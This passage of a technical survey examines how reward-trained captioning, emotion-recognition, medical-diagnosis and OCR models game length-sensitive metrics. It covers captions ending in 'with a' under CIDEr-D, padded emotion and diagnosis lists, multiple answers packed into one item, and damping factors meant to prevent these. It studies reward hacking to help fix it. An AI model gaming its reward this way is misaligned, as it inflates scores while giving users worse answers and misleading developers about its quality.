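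A system could still repeat high-confidence words until its caption reached the expected length, where the factor is 1. CIDEr-D therefore also clips counts, as BLEU does, so repetitions beyond the number in the reference add nothing to the numerator but still increase the denominator. In the example, the repeated "dog" now counts once, and the similarity drops from 0.46 to 0.11 before the length factor applies.

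The length factor barely affects a caption that stops two words early. If a caption consists of the first eight words of a ten-word reference and every n-gram has the same weight, the missing n-grams reduce the average similarity to 0.87, and the length factor takes off another 5%, for a score of 0.82. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the missing content and depends on which words are missing, so dropping "surfboard" lowers the score far more than dropping "of it".

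Vedantam and colleagues reported that CIDEr-D ranks captions much as CIDEr does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. As with the translation metrics, agreement on existing outputs is weak evidence that a metric will stay reliable when a model is trained to maximise it.

### Training on CIDEr-D produced captions ending in "with a"

The first prominent test came from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. They first trained a system to predict the next word of human captions, then trained it further with CIDEr-D as the reward. For each image, the system writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step. The update depends on the difference between their scores:

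advantage = reward of the sampled caption − reward of the greedy caption

The method is called "self-critical" because it compares each sample's score with that of the system's own normal output. Many later versions instead use the average score of several samples for the same image, which is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

Rennie and colleagues' best entry scored 114.7 on the MS COCO test server, compared with 104.9 for the previous best system. These were different systems, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. Luo (2020) reports in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* that the method became the standard way to train captioning models, and that researchers also applied it to summarization and speech recognition.

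Training worked properly only if the reward treated the end-of-sequence token as a word. When Rennie and colleagues left it out, fragments such as "with a" accounted for most of the gains in the score, despite the metric's length factor and clipping.

CIDEr-D rewards these fragments for much the same reason that F1 rewards guesses. Let C be the sum of the caption's squared n-gram weights and M the part of that sum that matches a reference. For a caption without repetitions, the similarity is proportional to M/√C. Adding an n-gram with a small weight w and a probability p of matching changes the expected value to (M + pw²)/√(C + w²), which is higher if p exceeds about M/(2C), or half the caption's weighted precision.

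That threshold is very low on MS COCO. CIDEr-D includes a factor of 10, and researchers usually multiply the result by another 100, so a reported score of 129 means an average similarity of about 0.13. If captions and references have similar total weights, precision is also about 0.13, and adding an n-gram raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% or 7% chance of matching. The exact threshold varies with the size of the n-gram, but a phrase that occurs in one of an image's five references would usually exceed it. The gain is small because common phrases have low weights, but the length factor can add to it. If a caption is two words shorter than a reference, adding "with a" raises the factor from 0.95 to 1.

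A caption such as "a man rides a wave on a surfboard in a" is over-generated, although it looks truncated. The description was complete at "surfboard", and the model added "in a" because the extra words produced a few more matches.

Scoring the end-of-sequence token penalises captions that end in a fragment. If a reference ends in "on a surfboard", its last n-grams now include "surfboard", "a surfboard" and "on a surfboard", each followed by the token. A caption with the same ending matches all three. Adding "in a" to that caption loses those matches and creates three n-grams, such as "a" followed by the token, that practically no human caption contains. Because these n-grams are rare, they have high weights and lower the similarity considerably.

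### How much the fragments were worth

Rennie and colleagues gave examples of the problem but no measurements. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, supplied them. They trained four captioning models on MS COCO that differed only in their random starting point, then continued each one with self-critical training in two ways, with and without the token in the reward. They also removed the fragments from the second set of captions and scored them again. These are the CIDEr-D scores on the test images:

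| Captions | Average of four models | Four models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the token | 128.9 | 133.0 |
| Trained without it | 130.9 | 134.9 |
| Trained without it, fragments removed | 127.3 | 131.2 |

The last row is strong evidence that the fragments produced the gain. If leaving out the token had also taught the models to describe images better, the cleaned captions should have kept some of the advantage, but they scored lower than captions from the models trained with the token. The share of captions ending in a fragment rose during training and levelled off at about half, and roughly 90% of those captions ended in "a". Hu and colleagues could not find a simple rule for which captions ended in a fragment.

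They attribute the token's effect to its weight, which they say exceeds that of words like "a" and "the". But under CIDEr's formula, the token on its own has a weight of zero because it ends every reference, so the effect must come from the longer n-grams that contain it. The rarity counts have to include the token too. When Hu and colleagues included it in only the reward or only the rarity counts, the models still produced fragments and scored lower than with the token in both.

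Three published systems also scored higher when retrained without the token. AoANet gained 3.4 points on the test images and 4.1 on the validation images, X-Transformer gained 1.7 and 2.2, and a combination of ExpansionNet models gained 1.6 and 2.7.

These gains are large for the field. AoANet's published score was 129.8 in 2019, and X-Transformer reached 132.8 the following year. AoANet could have closed that three-point gap by adding fragments.

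Hu and colleagues looked for the code of 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022. Twelve systems used the token, eight left it out, and the code for the other five could not be found. They had to check the code because half of an affected system's captions look normal, so a few good examples in a paper can't rule out the problem. M2, which reported a score of 131.2 in 2020, was one of the eight. AoANet, trained with the token, scored 1.4 points less, but this gap is smaller than the average gain from fragments, so the scores don't show which system describes images better.

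The benchmark gave developers little reason to fix this. It scored captions without the token, so training without it matched the published metric more closely, and developers who added it lost points. Hu and colleagues wrote a software library, *SacreEOS* (2023), rather than asking the field to settle on one version. It generates a short code that researchers can print beside their results to declare how they handled the token. In its small demonstration, training without the token produced 531 captions with fragments, compared with none when training included it. The code makes comparisons fairer only if researchers report it honestly, because the library cannot verify a code entered by hand.

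### CIDEr-R: a tolerance that grows with the reference

A σ of 6 words suits MS COCO, whose captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) uses #PraCegoVer, a dataset of Portuguese image descriptions that Instagram users write for people with visual impairments. The descriptions average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8, and each image has only one description.

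When they trained AoANet on this dataset with CIDEr-D as the reward, it repeated words to reach the length of the reference. One caption of an aerial photograph used "aérea" (aerial) three times in a row and "casas" (houses) six times. Clipping was meant to prevent this, but it only removes the credit for the repeated words. The caption still gets credit for being the right length, which is large when references are long. Against a 38-word reference, a 20-word caption has a length factor of 0.011. Repeating 18 of its words once raises the factor to 1, a 90-fold increase, while only roughly halving the single-word similarity.

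CIDEr-R makes the tolerated difference proportional to the reference's length L:

length penalty = exp(−d²/L²)

It also penalises repetition. If a word occurs in both captions but k times more or fewer in the output, it contributes a factor of 1/(1 + k). A word that occurs only in the output, m times, contributes 1/m. CIDEr-R multiplies these factors together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of words in the output. It then combines the two penalties:

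CIDEr-R factor = (repetition penalty)^0.8 × (length penalty)^0.2

dos Santos and colleagues chose the exponents by random search. The small exponent on length makes the damping very weak, as a few cases show:

| Reference length | Output length | CIDEr-D factor | CIDEr-R length penalty | After the 0.2 exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
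| 38 | 20 | 0.011 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 38 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The length part of the factor never falls below exp(−0.2), or 0.82, however short the output, so although CIDEr-R removes the incentive to pad, it relies almost entirely on the score lost for missing content to discourage truncation. dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that these exponents produce shorter captions than a version with only the length penalty. For the aerial photograph, the model trained on CIDEr-R wrote a 12-word caption with no repeated nouns, while the reference has 23 words. Both models left out the bridge that the reference describes and named a city that it doesn't mention.

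The measured results are mixed. In each cell below, the first number is for the model trained on CIDEr-D and the second for the one trained on CIDEr-R. SPICE, a separate metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in captions, is not available for Portuguese.

| Training and test data | CIDEr-D score | CIDEr-R score | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 120.5; 116.2 | 121.6; 124.2 | 21.1; 20.3 |
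| MS COCO subset, one reference per image | 97.9; 93.5 | 101.0; 110.5 | 22.7; 23.5 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | 9.5; 10.9 | 10.2; 16.1 | – |
| #PraCegoVer, random sample of all lengths | 4.7; 3.3 | 10.8; 12.6 | – |

Each model should do better on the metric it was trained on, so the other metrics are more informative. The model trained on CIDEr-R scored higher than the one trained on CIDEr-D on SPICE when each image had a single reference, and even on CIDEr-D for Portuguese descriptions of up to 20 words. It scored lower on SPICE for ordinary MS COCO captions. On the random sample of about 63,000 Portuguese descriptions, which has the long and variable references that motivated the new metric, it scored lower on everything except CIDEr-R, with BLEU falling from 1.6 to 0.7 and METEOR from 7.1 to 5.0. Dos Santos and colleagues discount BLEU and METEOR because they agree poorly with human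 judgment. That is reasonable, but it leaves hand-picked captions as the main evidence of improvement on that sample.

CIDEr-R ranked captions about as accurately as CIDEr-D, with an advantage of 1.2 percentage points on pairs of machine-written captions with a single reference. Dos Santos and colleagues also constructed 15 comparisons to expose weaknesses, using examples such as a fluent caption with the wrong animal. CIDEr-R scored the correct caption higher in 4 of them, CIDEr-D in 1, and SPICE in 11, although SPICE too made mistakes on captions with repeated words.

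### Captions that end too early

More recent captioning models often have the opposite problem. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, studied models that write about ten words when users want a detailed description. They attribute this to ordinary next-token training on human captions, not to reward hacking. Every caption contains an end-of-sequence token and most captions are short, so the model learns to stop early even when it could say more about the image.

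Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva's remedy, end-of-sequence debiasing, uses no references and no reward. After the model writes a caption, the update slightly lowers the probability of the token that ended it. The update does not specify what to write instead, so they relied on the model's earlier training to keep the extra text grammatical and related to the image.

They applied this to three models already trained on MS COCO: BLIP-2 with the language model OPT, BLIP-2 with T5, and PaliGemma. The first three columns of results are for DCI, a set of images with detailed captions averaging 45 words. CAPTURE is an F1 score over objects, attributes and relations, and GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5. The last two columns, for MS COCO, give the percentage of the reference's objects that the caption mentions and the percentage of the caption's objects that are not in the reference.

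| Model | Words | CAPTURE | Coherence | Objects covered | Objects not in reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT, before | 12.0 | 35.4 | 3.10 | 48.6 | 2.5 |
| BLIP-2 OPT, after | 34.0 | 44.2 | 2.41 | 60.8 | 6.2 |
| BLIP-2 T5, before | 10.1 | 34.6 | 3.03 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
| BLIP-2 T5, after | 39.0 | 46.5 | 3.51 | 60.8 | 7.3 |
| PaliGemma, before | 10.3 | 35.0 | 3.42 | 54.9 | 3.8 |
| PaliGemma, after | 22.8 | 43.8 | 3.41 | 57.9 | 4.3 |

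The rise in CAPTURE is weaker evidence of better captions than it seems. At an F1 of 0.35, adding a detail raises the expected score if the detail has more than about a 17% chance of being correct. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also tried blocking the end-of-sequence token during generation, without further training. This raised BLIP-2 T5's CAPTURE score to 40.9, but coherence fell to 2.17, and the output was often several generic captions strung together.

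A retrieval test gives better evidence that much of the added detail was real, since generic padding would not help to tell one street scene from another. A separate program searched 1,000 street scenes for the right image using only its caption. It ranked the right image first 27% of the time with PaliGemma's original captions and 59% of the time with the longer ones.

The main drawback is invented detail. The share of objects not in the reference roughly tripled for BLIP-2 T5 and more than doubled for BLIP-2 OPT. Some of those objects may be in the image, since MS COCO's references are short and leave things out, but a second measure of hallucination also got worse for all three models. The drop in coherence for BLIP-2 OPT may come from suppressing the newline that the model uses to end its captions. OPT has a different end-of-sequence token, so the model may have lost its usual way of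 finishing a text.

Debiasing also has no natural stopping point, because its objective lowers the probability of ending at any length, including the right one. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva used a very low learning rate and stopped when captions reached 60 tokens, the most that fitted in their hardware's memory. They found that longer training brought more hallucination and repetition. Where detailed human captions exist, they recommend only a brief round of debiasing followed by ordinary training on those captions.

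CIDEr could not measure the improvement. On DOCCI, a dataset whose captions average 136 words, all three original models scored 0.00, and the best debiased model scored 0.51. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suggest that longer references create more chances for a mismatch. The length factor is a more likely explanation if they used the common software, which calculates CIDEr-D under the name CIDEr. A 12-word caption is 124 words short of a 136-word reference, which makes the factor about 10⁻⁹³, so even a perfectly accurate caption of that length would score zero.

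## List answers: emotion labels and diagnoses that multiply under training

An unnecessary item in a list is harder to spot than a stray "with a" at the end of a caption, because it looks like the other items. Some tasks also have no fixed number of items, since a person can show several emotions at once and a set of symptoms can have several explanations. Some models trained on lists of emotions or diagnoses learned to write far more items than the task called for.

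### A metric that groups synonyms

*AffectGPT-R1* trains a model to list the emotions of a person in a short video, using the picture, the sound and the words spoken. The model can answer with any emotion words, so an exact comparison with the reference would be unfair. A model that answered "joyful" would get no credit if the reference was "happy". The metric therefore maps every word to a group in three steps:

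1. It replaces different forms of a word with one base form, so "happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with a single word, so "joyful" also becomes "happy".
3. It looks the word up on an emotion wheel, a chart with broad emotions at the centre and finer ones around the edge, and replaces each outer emotion with the inner one it belongs to.

The metric then removes duplicates and calculates precision, recall and F1 over the remaining groups. Because psychologists do not agree on a single emotion wheel, it repeats this with five wheels and averages the F1 scores.

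Removing duplicates lets a model add synonyms without lowering its score. Suppose the reference is "happy, surprised". The answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The answer "happy, joyful, cheerful" gets the same score, because the metric maps all three words to "happy" and counts it once.

If a guessed fourth word falls into the "happy" group, the score stays at 0.67. If it matches "surprised", the score rises to 1, and if it adds a wrong group, the score drops to 0.5. A match raises the score twice as much as a miss lowers it, so guessing raises the expected score if a match is more than half as likely as a miss. This is the usual F1 rule for adding an item, except that words in groups already listed do not count as misses. The wheels also group words differently, so a duplicate on one wheel may match the reference on another.

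The grouping limits the penalty for a long list. Suppose a wheel has eight inner emotions and the reference covers three of them. A list that names all eight has an F1 of 0.55, whether it uses eight words or eighty. A careful two-word answer with one word right scores only 0.40.

*AffectGPT-R1* used this metric as the reward in GRPO, with 1,000 human-labelled videos and four rollouts per video. The model's lists grew long because each extra word was another chance of a match. The paper also attributes the growth to the lack of a penalty for synonyms. An exact synonym leaves the score unchanged, so the reward did not directly encourage adding synonyms, but it did not discourage those that came with the guesses. The researchers had removed one possible restraint on the lists by dropping a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. They dropped it because it held back performance.

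### Three factors for overlong lists

The remedy in *AffectGPT-R1* is length damping on one side. If the output has no more emotion words than the reference, the score stays as it is. If it has more, the reward is the score multiplied by one of three factors, where a is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output:

reciprocal of the excess = 1 / (c − a + 1)

ratio of counts = a / c

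ratio of logarithms = log a / log c

The factors count words before any grouping, so synonyms are no longer free. They work differently as lists get longer:

| Reference words | Output words | Reciprocal of the excess | Ratio of counts | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
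| 8 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The reciprocal depends on the number of surplus words, so one extra word halves the reward however long the reference is. The ratio of counts depends only on the answer's length relative to the reference's. The ratio of logarithms is the mildest for most references, and *AffectGPT-R1* describes it as the loosest of the three. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so if the reference has a single word, any longer list gets a reward of zero, as "happy, joyful" would against the reference "happy". If all four rollouts in a group had two or more words, they would all get zero and the video would provide no training signal. Adding one to both counts before taking the logarithms would avoid this and give a factor of 0.63 for a two-word answer to a one-word reference.

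The factors also affect when a guess is worthwhile. Suppose the reference has four words, each in its own group, and a model has listed four words, of which three match. Without damping, adding a fifth word in a new group raises the expected score if the word has more than a 37.5% chance of matching. With the ratio of logarithms, it needs a 92% chance. With either of the other factors, even a word that is certain to match would lower the reward.

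On a harder video, where only one of the first four words matches, the fifth word needs a 12.5% chance of matching without damping, 31% with the ratio of logarithms and 41% with the ratio of counts. The reciprocal still rules it out. So the two milder factors, like F1 itself, restrain guessing least when the model is doing badly.

None of the factors applies to short lists, so a model that leaves out emotions loses only the score for the missing matches. BLEU's brevity penalty does the opposite and penalises only outputs that are too short.

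### What the factors cost

All three factors stopped the overlong lists. A follow-up paper, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), republished the comparison and added repeated runs. The scores are for 532 test videos, on the same metric without damping. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Factor used in training | *AffectGPT-R1* | *AffectGPT-RL*, one run | *AffectGPT-RL*, three runs |
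|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the excess | 67.44 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |
| Ratio of counts | 67.79 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| Ratio of logarithms | 68.05 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| None | 68.39 | 68.39 | – |

In the single runs, the score falls steadily as the factor gets stricter. The repeated runs don't support that ordering, since the two milder factors score about the same and only the reciprocal is slightly lower. The undamped model has no repeated runs, so its lead of 0.34 over the best damped one could be due to chance. The comparison also records overlong output only as present or absent, so it doesn't show how many words each factor removed.

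The overlong lists contributed little to the improvement from training. The model scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning, and its score rose by 5.9 points without damping and by about 5.5 with either of the milder factors, which shortened the lists. By contrast, the captioning models trained without the end-of-sequence token lost their advantage once the fragments were removed. Lian and colleagues also trained the earlier model on the same 1,000 videos by ordinary next-token prediction, which raised its score only to 62.84, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

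A developer who looked only at the score would still choose the undamped model, because it scores highest. Its long lists burden the reader and take the model longer to write, but the metric doesn't measure either effect.

Both papers report that the reciprocal caused "reward degradation", and both recommend the other two factors for that reason. Neither defines the term where it presents the results, but it presumably means that the reward declined or stopped improving during training. The formula suggests why this could happen. If the reference has four words, a list with all four and one extra gets 0.89 × 0.50, or 0.44, while a four-word list with only two correct gets 0.50. In this case, the reciprocal trains the model to prefer the worse answer. The ratio of counts avoids this by giving the five-word list 0.71.

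Damping on one task did not prevent over-generation on others. Lian and colleagues tested their model on sentiment analysis, where "positive" or "negative" would do. Its average score over four datasets was 83.0, down from 84.2 before reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop partly to a tendency to add finer emotion words where one broad label was enough. The model's score on the main test in that comparison, 68.05, matches that of the model trained with the ratio of logarithms, so the tendency apparently persisted with damping. This is plausible, because the model was trained with the damping factor to match the number of words in the references, which were lists of specific emotions. On four datasets of basic emotions, the average rose from 68.4 to 78.9, so the training did more good than harm overall.

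### A ratio without a cap

This kind of damping can reward truncation if it also applies to lists shorter than the reference. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains another emotion model, HyDRA, which proposes several explanations of a video and checks each against the evidence before it answers. The accuracy part of its reward is the same average F1 over five wheels, multiplied by a length factor meant to prevent reward hacking. The printed formula for this factor divides the number of reference words by the number of predicted words. This is the same ratio of counts, but it applies to short lists as well as long ones, so a list shorter than the reference gets a factor above 1.

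For a short list, the ratio is above 1. The effect is clear for a reference with four words in different groups:

| Output | F1 | With the printed ratio | With the ratio capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word, correct | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 words, both correct | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 words, all correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 words, 4 correct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the printed ratio, the best answer is a single word that the model is sure of. If t of the words match and no two words share a group, the reward is

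(a/c) × 2t/(a + c) = precision × 2a/(a + c)

The score no longer includes recall. It is precision multiplied by a factor that increases as the list gets shorter, so adding a word raises the score only if it raises precision enough to offset the extra length.

Liu and colleagues don't mention a cap when they define the factor or describe the accuracy reward. They state that they normalised every part of the reward to between 0 and 1 before weighting it, but not how. Only a cap on the ratio itself would solve the problem. If they instead cut off values above 1 after multiplying, the first three answers in the table would all get 1, so the model would gain nothing by completing the list and would risk an error with each new word. If they divided by the largest possible value, the single word would still come first.

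The results suggest that the lists did not shrink to one-word answers. Reinforcement learning with the accuracy reward alone raised F1 from 45.9 to 49.3 on the coarser of two groupings and from 24.2 to 25.7 on the finer one. One-word answers should have lowered recall and probably F1. The software may cap the ratio even though the formula doesn't, or the penalty for moving away from the starting model may have kept the lists at a reasonable length. But F1 is weak evidence of list length, because several reference words can fall into only one or two groups, and a short answer then loses little. Comparing output and reference lengths during training, as with BLEU, would reveal both lists that are too short and what Liu and colleagues call "label dumping", predicting extra labels to raise the reward.

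### Medical models that list possible answers

Doctors often begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained models to answer medical questions with a similar list, ordered from most to least likely. They started with a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and 14,382 questions converted from multiple-choice exams. Each question has one reference answer. They compared three rewards:

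- **Accuracy.** The reward is 1 if the reference answer occurs anywhere in the list and 0 if it does not.
- **Reciprocal rank.** The reward is 1/r, where r is the position of the first correct item. It is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.
- **Judged reciprocal rank.** The formula is the same, but another language model decides whether an item means the same as the reference. The other two rewards need the reference's wording to appear in the item.

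With one reference answer, the accuracy reward is recall, so adding items never lowers it. Under reciprocal rank, a wrong item lowers the reward only if it comes before the correct one, so a model can add items to the end of the list without losing reward.

The table shows the average list length and two scores, both judged by a language model. The first is the percentage of lists that include the reference answer, and the second is the average reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100.

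| Model | Items per list | Includes the answer | Reciprocal rank | Average position of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.4 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 1.45 |
| Before training, asked to reason first | 185.7 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 1.91 |
| Trained on accuracy | 5.9 | 56.6 | 40.3 | 2.07 |
| Trained on reciprocal rank | 17.0 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 2.11 |
| Trained on judged reciprocal rank | 4.5 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 1.64 |

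All three rewards improved the lists on both scores. But the model trained on ordinary reciprocal rank wrote almost four times as many items as the one trained on the judged version. The longer lists included the correct answer only 0.7 percentage points more often and ranked it lower on average, so most of the extra items did little for the reader.

The incentives alone don't explain why lists were longer under reciprocal rank than under accuracy. A correct answer in 17th place earns 1 under the accuracy reward but only 0.06 under reciprocal rank, so padding should be more attractive under accuracy. GRPO's scaling may be one reason. If only one list in a group has the answer, that list gets the same advantage under either reward, however low the answer ranks. This would make the two incentives more alike but would not reverse them. The average may also exaggerate the typical length, since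 98 lists of 5 items and 2 lists of 600 average about 17 items. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe this model's long lists as diverse, unlike the repetitive ones from some of their other models.

The judged reward had no length penalty but produced the shortest lists of the three, probably because it accepts different wordings. If only the reference's own words count, a model can gain by listing both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but a judge that recognises either term makes the second unnecessary. Judged scores may overstate how well the model trained on this reward performs, because they use the same kind of judgment. When wording had to match exactly, that model's lists included the answer least often, at 14.9%, against 22.1% for the model trained on accuracy and 21.0% for the one trained on ordinary reciprocal rank.

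### Several answers inside one item

Limiting the number of items does not prevent padding if a model can put several answers in each one. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained a model to give a single short answer, and gave it a reward of 1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its answer. The model often wrote several answers in the space for one, which raised its chance of a match.

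This is a clear case of over-generation, because the reward encouraged a form of answer that the evaluation rejected. The judge had instructions to reject any answer that covered several possibilities, and the share it accepted fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2% after. When the researchers asked this model for a ranked list, it also packed several answers into individual items, and the judge found the reference answer in only 3.6% of its lists.

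A language model judge prevents this only if its instructions are strict. The evaluation prompts required each item to contain one focused answer, and ruled out repeated terms and broad labels such as "infection" unless they precisely matched the reference. A model trained with a simpler judge prompt learned to give vague or grouped answers. Its judged reciprocal rank in the final evaluation was 26.2, compared with 48.7 for the model trained with the fuller prompt. Switching the judge from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same instructions, lowered the share of lists containing the correct answer only slightly, from 60.9% to 59.3%.

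### Lists of more than 700 items

The problem was much worse with other starting models. After training on the accuracy or reciprocal-rank reward, four of them wrote lists that averaged over 700 items. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the lists ended in repetition and that training had made the stop token less likely.

Repeating an item cannot raise either reward, because a second copy can't match anything new. Repetition also occurs without reinforcement learning. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B averaged 186 items when asked to reason first, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, averaged 95 items, or 483 when asked to reason. A long, repetitive list is therefore not enough to show reward hacking.

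For the four models that passed 700 items, however, most of the length came from training. Before training, three of them averaged fewer than 5 items with either type of prompt, and the fourth, m1, averaged between 13 and 19. Longer lists may have included the answer more often at first, so training made the models less likely to stop. The models may then have run out of new answers and started repeating themselves. Neither reward changes after the first correct item, so neither would push the models to stop.

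One starting model, AlphaMed, avoided the collapse. It had already been trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, and list training then raised the share of its lists that contained the correct answer from 19.3% to 57.3%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues take this as support for training on simple answer formats before lists. A single model is limited evidence, especially since m1 had also been trained on medical questions and its lists still grew past 700 entries. m1's earlier training, however, consisted of imitating a stronger model's answers.

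Lists this long also make accuracy comparisons misleading. Qwen3 4B, one of the four, reached 71.6% after training on the accuracy reward, and the study calls it competitive with the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 68.5%. But Gemini's lists averaged 3.4 items, so each distinct item Qwen3 listed beyond the first few was an extra attempt at the answer, though its repeated items gave it no advantage.

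### When a longer list of diagnoses is useful

A list of several diagnoses can be better than a single answer even when only one is right. Taveekitworachai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which clinicians who saw an AI system's incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it. A list of alternatives might make a reader less likely to accept the first suggestion, although Taveekitworachai and colleagues did not test their lists on clinicians.

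The first few items in a list add the most. Prompted without further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an acceptable single answer to 49.2% of the questions, while its short lists included an acceptable answer for 68.5%. Thirteen of the fifteen models tested this way did better with lists. Some improvement is automatic because a list has more chances to be right, but a reader can reasonably check three or four possibilities. Checking 17 takes much more work, and the comparison of rewards suggests it would rarely turn up an answer missing from a well-ordered list of four or five.

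Longer lists are also useful when a question has several valid answers. To test this, Taveekitworachai and colleagues took 1,149 exam questions for which experts had noted every valid answer, and checked the lists from the model trained on judged reciprocal rank. Using exact matching, they found that 233 lists included the exam's official answer. Another 43 missed it but included a different valid answer. Scoring against the official answer alone counted these 43 as failures, but they made up only about 5% of all failures. Of the 233 lists, 133 included every valid answer, and 55 of those were for questions with more than one. The other 100 were incomplete, but the accuracy reward gives full marks for one match, so it did not distinguish them from complete lists.

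This makes the right length hard to enforce with a formula. The factors from *AffectGPT-R1* treat the reference's length as correct, but here every reference has a single answer. For a list of n items, the reciprocal of the excess and the ratio of counts would both be 1/n, and the ratio of logarithms would be zero for any list longer than one item. All three would push the model back towards single answers, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

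Taveekitworachai and colleagues also studied rewards that subtract a penalty for long lists. Such a penalty can leave room for several answers even when the number of valid answers is unknown. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per item. Under the accuracy reward, another item is worth adding if it has more than a 1% chance of supplying an answer that the earlier items missed. Under reciprocal rank, a match in place n earns only 1/n, so the required chance is n%, or 5% for the fifth item and 20% for the twentieth. The same penalty therefore produces much shorter lists under reciprocal rank. Developers have to decide how much a missed diagnosis matters compared with another item to check, and that depends on the illness. A rare but fatal condition may belong on the list at a probability too low to justify including a minor one.

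## Document transcription: damping in both directions

Unlike a list of diagnoses, a transcription has a roughly fixed length because the text is already on the page. A length correction can therefore treat the reference's length as roughly right and discourage both shorter and longer outputs. The most fully documented correction of this kind is for OCRia-1, a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes page images. Rangapur and colleagues first trained it to imitate transcriptions of about 101,000 pages, then used GRPO on 11,234 pages with 12 rollouts per page. The model writes text in Markdown and tables in HTML.

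The correction still needs some tolerance, because the references aren't perfect. For half of the pages used in reinforcement learning, another model wrote the reference from the page image alone. If that model skipped a footnote, a correct output would be longer than the reference.

### Scores that ignore surplus text

OCRia-1's reward has 34 components, each between 0 and 1. Twenty-two are scores, which add to the reward, and 12 are penalties, which subtract from it when the output has a particular error. Several of the scores measure only recall:

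| Score | What it measures | What limits surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Share of tests passed for required content, modelled on a public benchmark, olmOCR-bench | Length gate |
| Chart values | Share of the reference's data points placed under the right labels | Length gate |
| Formulas | Share of the reference's formulas reproduced | No penalty of its own |
| Formatting | Whether the page's bold, italic and other marks appear | Penalty for more marks than the page has |
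| Region coverage | Share of the page's regions to which the output assigns text | Penalty for empty, repeated or invented region markers |

The formatting score checks whether words that are bold on the page are also bold in the output, so a model could raise its score by making everything bold. Rangapur and colleagues added the penalty on excess marks for this reason.

Another component, edit similarity, does fall when the output contains surplus text. But Rangapur and colleagues found that it barely varies between rollouts, so it rarely determines which rollout ranks highest. The reward therefore needs other defences against padding.

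### How the length gate works

Rangapur and colleagues multiply seven of the scores by a factor they call a length gate. These are the benchmark tests, edit similarity, chart values and four scores for tables. If n is the length of the output in characters and n* the length of the reference, the gate is the product of three factors:

overlong factor = 1 if x ≤ 1.5, (4 − x)/2.5 if x is between 1.5 and 4, and 0 if x ≥ 4, where x = n/(n* + 250/1.5)

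short factor = 1 if y ≥ 0.6, 0.3 + 0.7 × (y − 0.2)/0.4 if y is between 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.3 if y ≤ 0.2, where y = (n + 250)/n*

repetition factor = 1 − share of the output that is runaway repetition

A separate length penalty subtracts from the reward once the output reaches 1.3 times the reference's length or 250 characters more than the reference, whichever is longer. The penalty then grows steadily to its maximum.

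The table shows the effect for a 3,000-character reference. The short outputs transcribe part of the page correctly, and the long ones contain the whole page followed by non-repeating filler. The benchmark column assumes that the tests are spread evenly over the page.

| Output length | Gate | Benchmark tests × gate | Edit similarity × gate | Length penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
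| 600 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 6,900 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 12,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gate has a wide dead band, so any output for this page between 1,550 and 4,750 characters keeps all its credit unless it repeats itself. Without the gate, the 9,000-character output would get full marks on the benchmark tests.

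Some of the seven scores already penalize missing text, but four measure only tables and need the short factor to do so. If a table takes up 600 of the page's 3,000 characters, a model could transcribe only the table and get full marks on those four. The short factor cuts that credit to 0.45.

The 250-character allowance keeps the gate from reducing credit for small differences on short pages. For a 100-character reference, an output can reach 400 characters before the gate reduces its credit, though the length penalty starts at 350. The short factor never applies to references of 416 characters or fewer, because 250 characters is at least 60% of their length.

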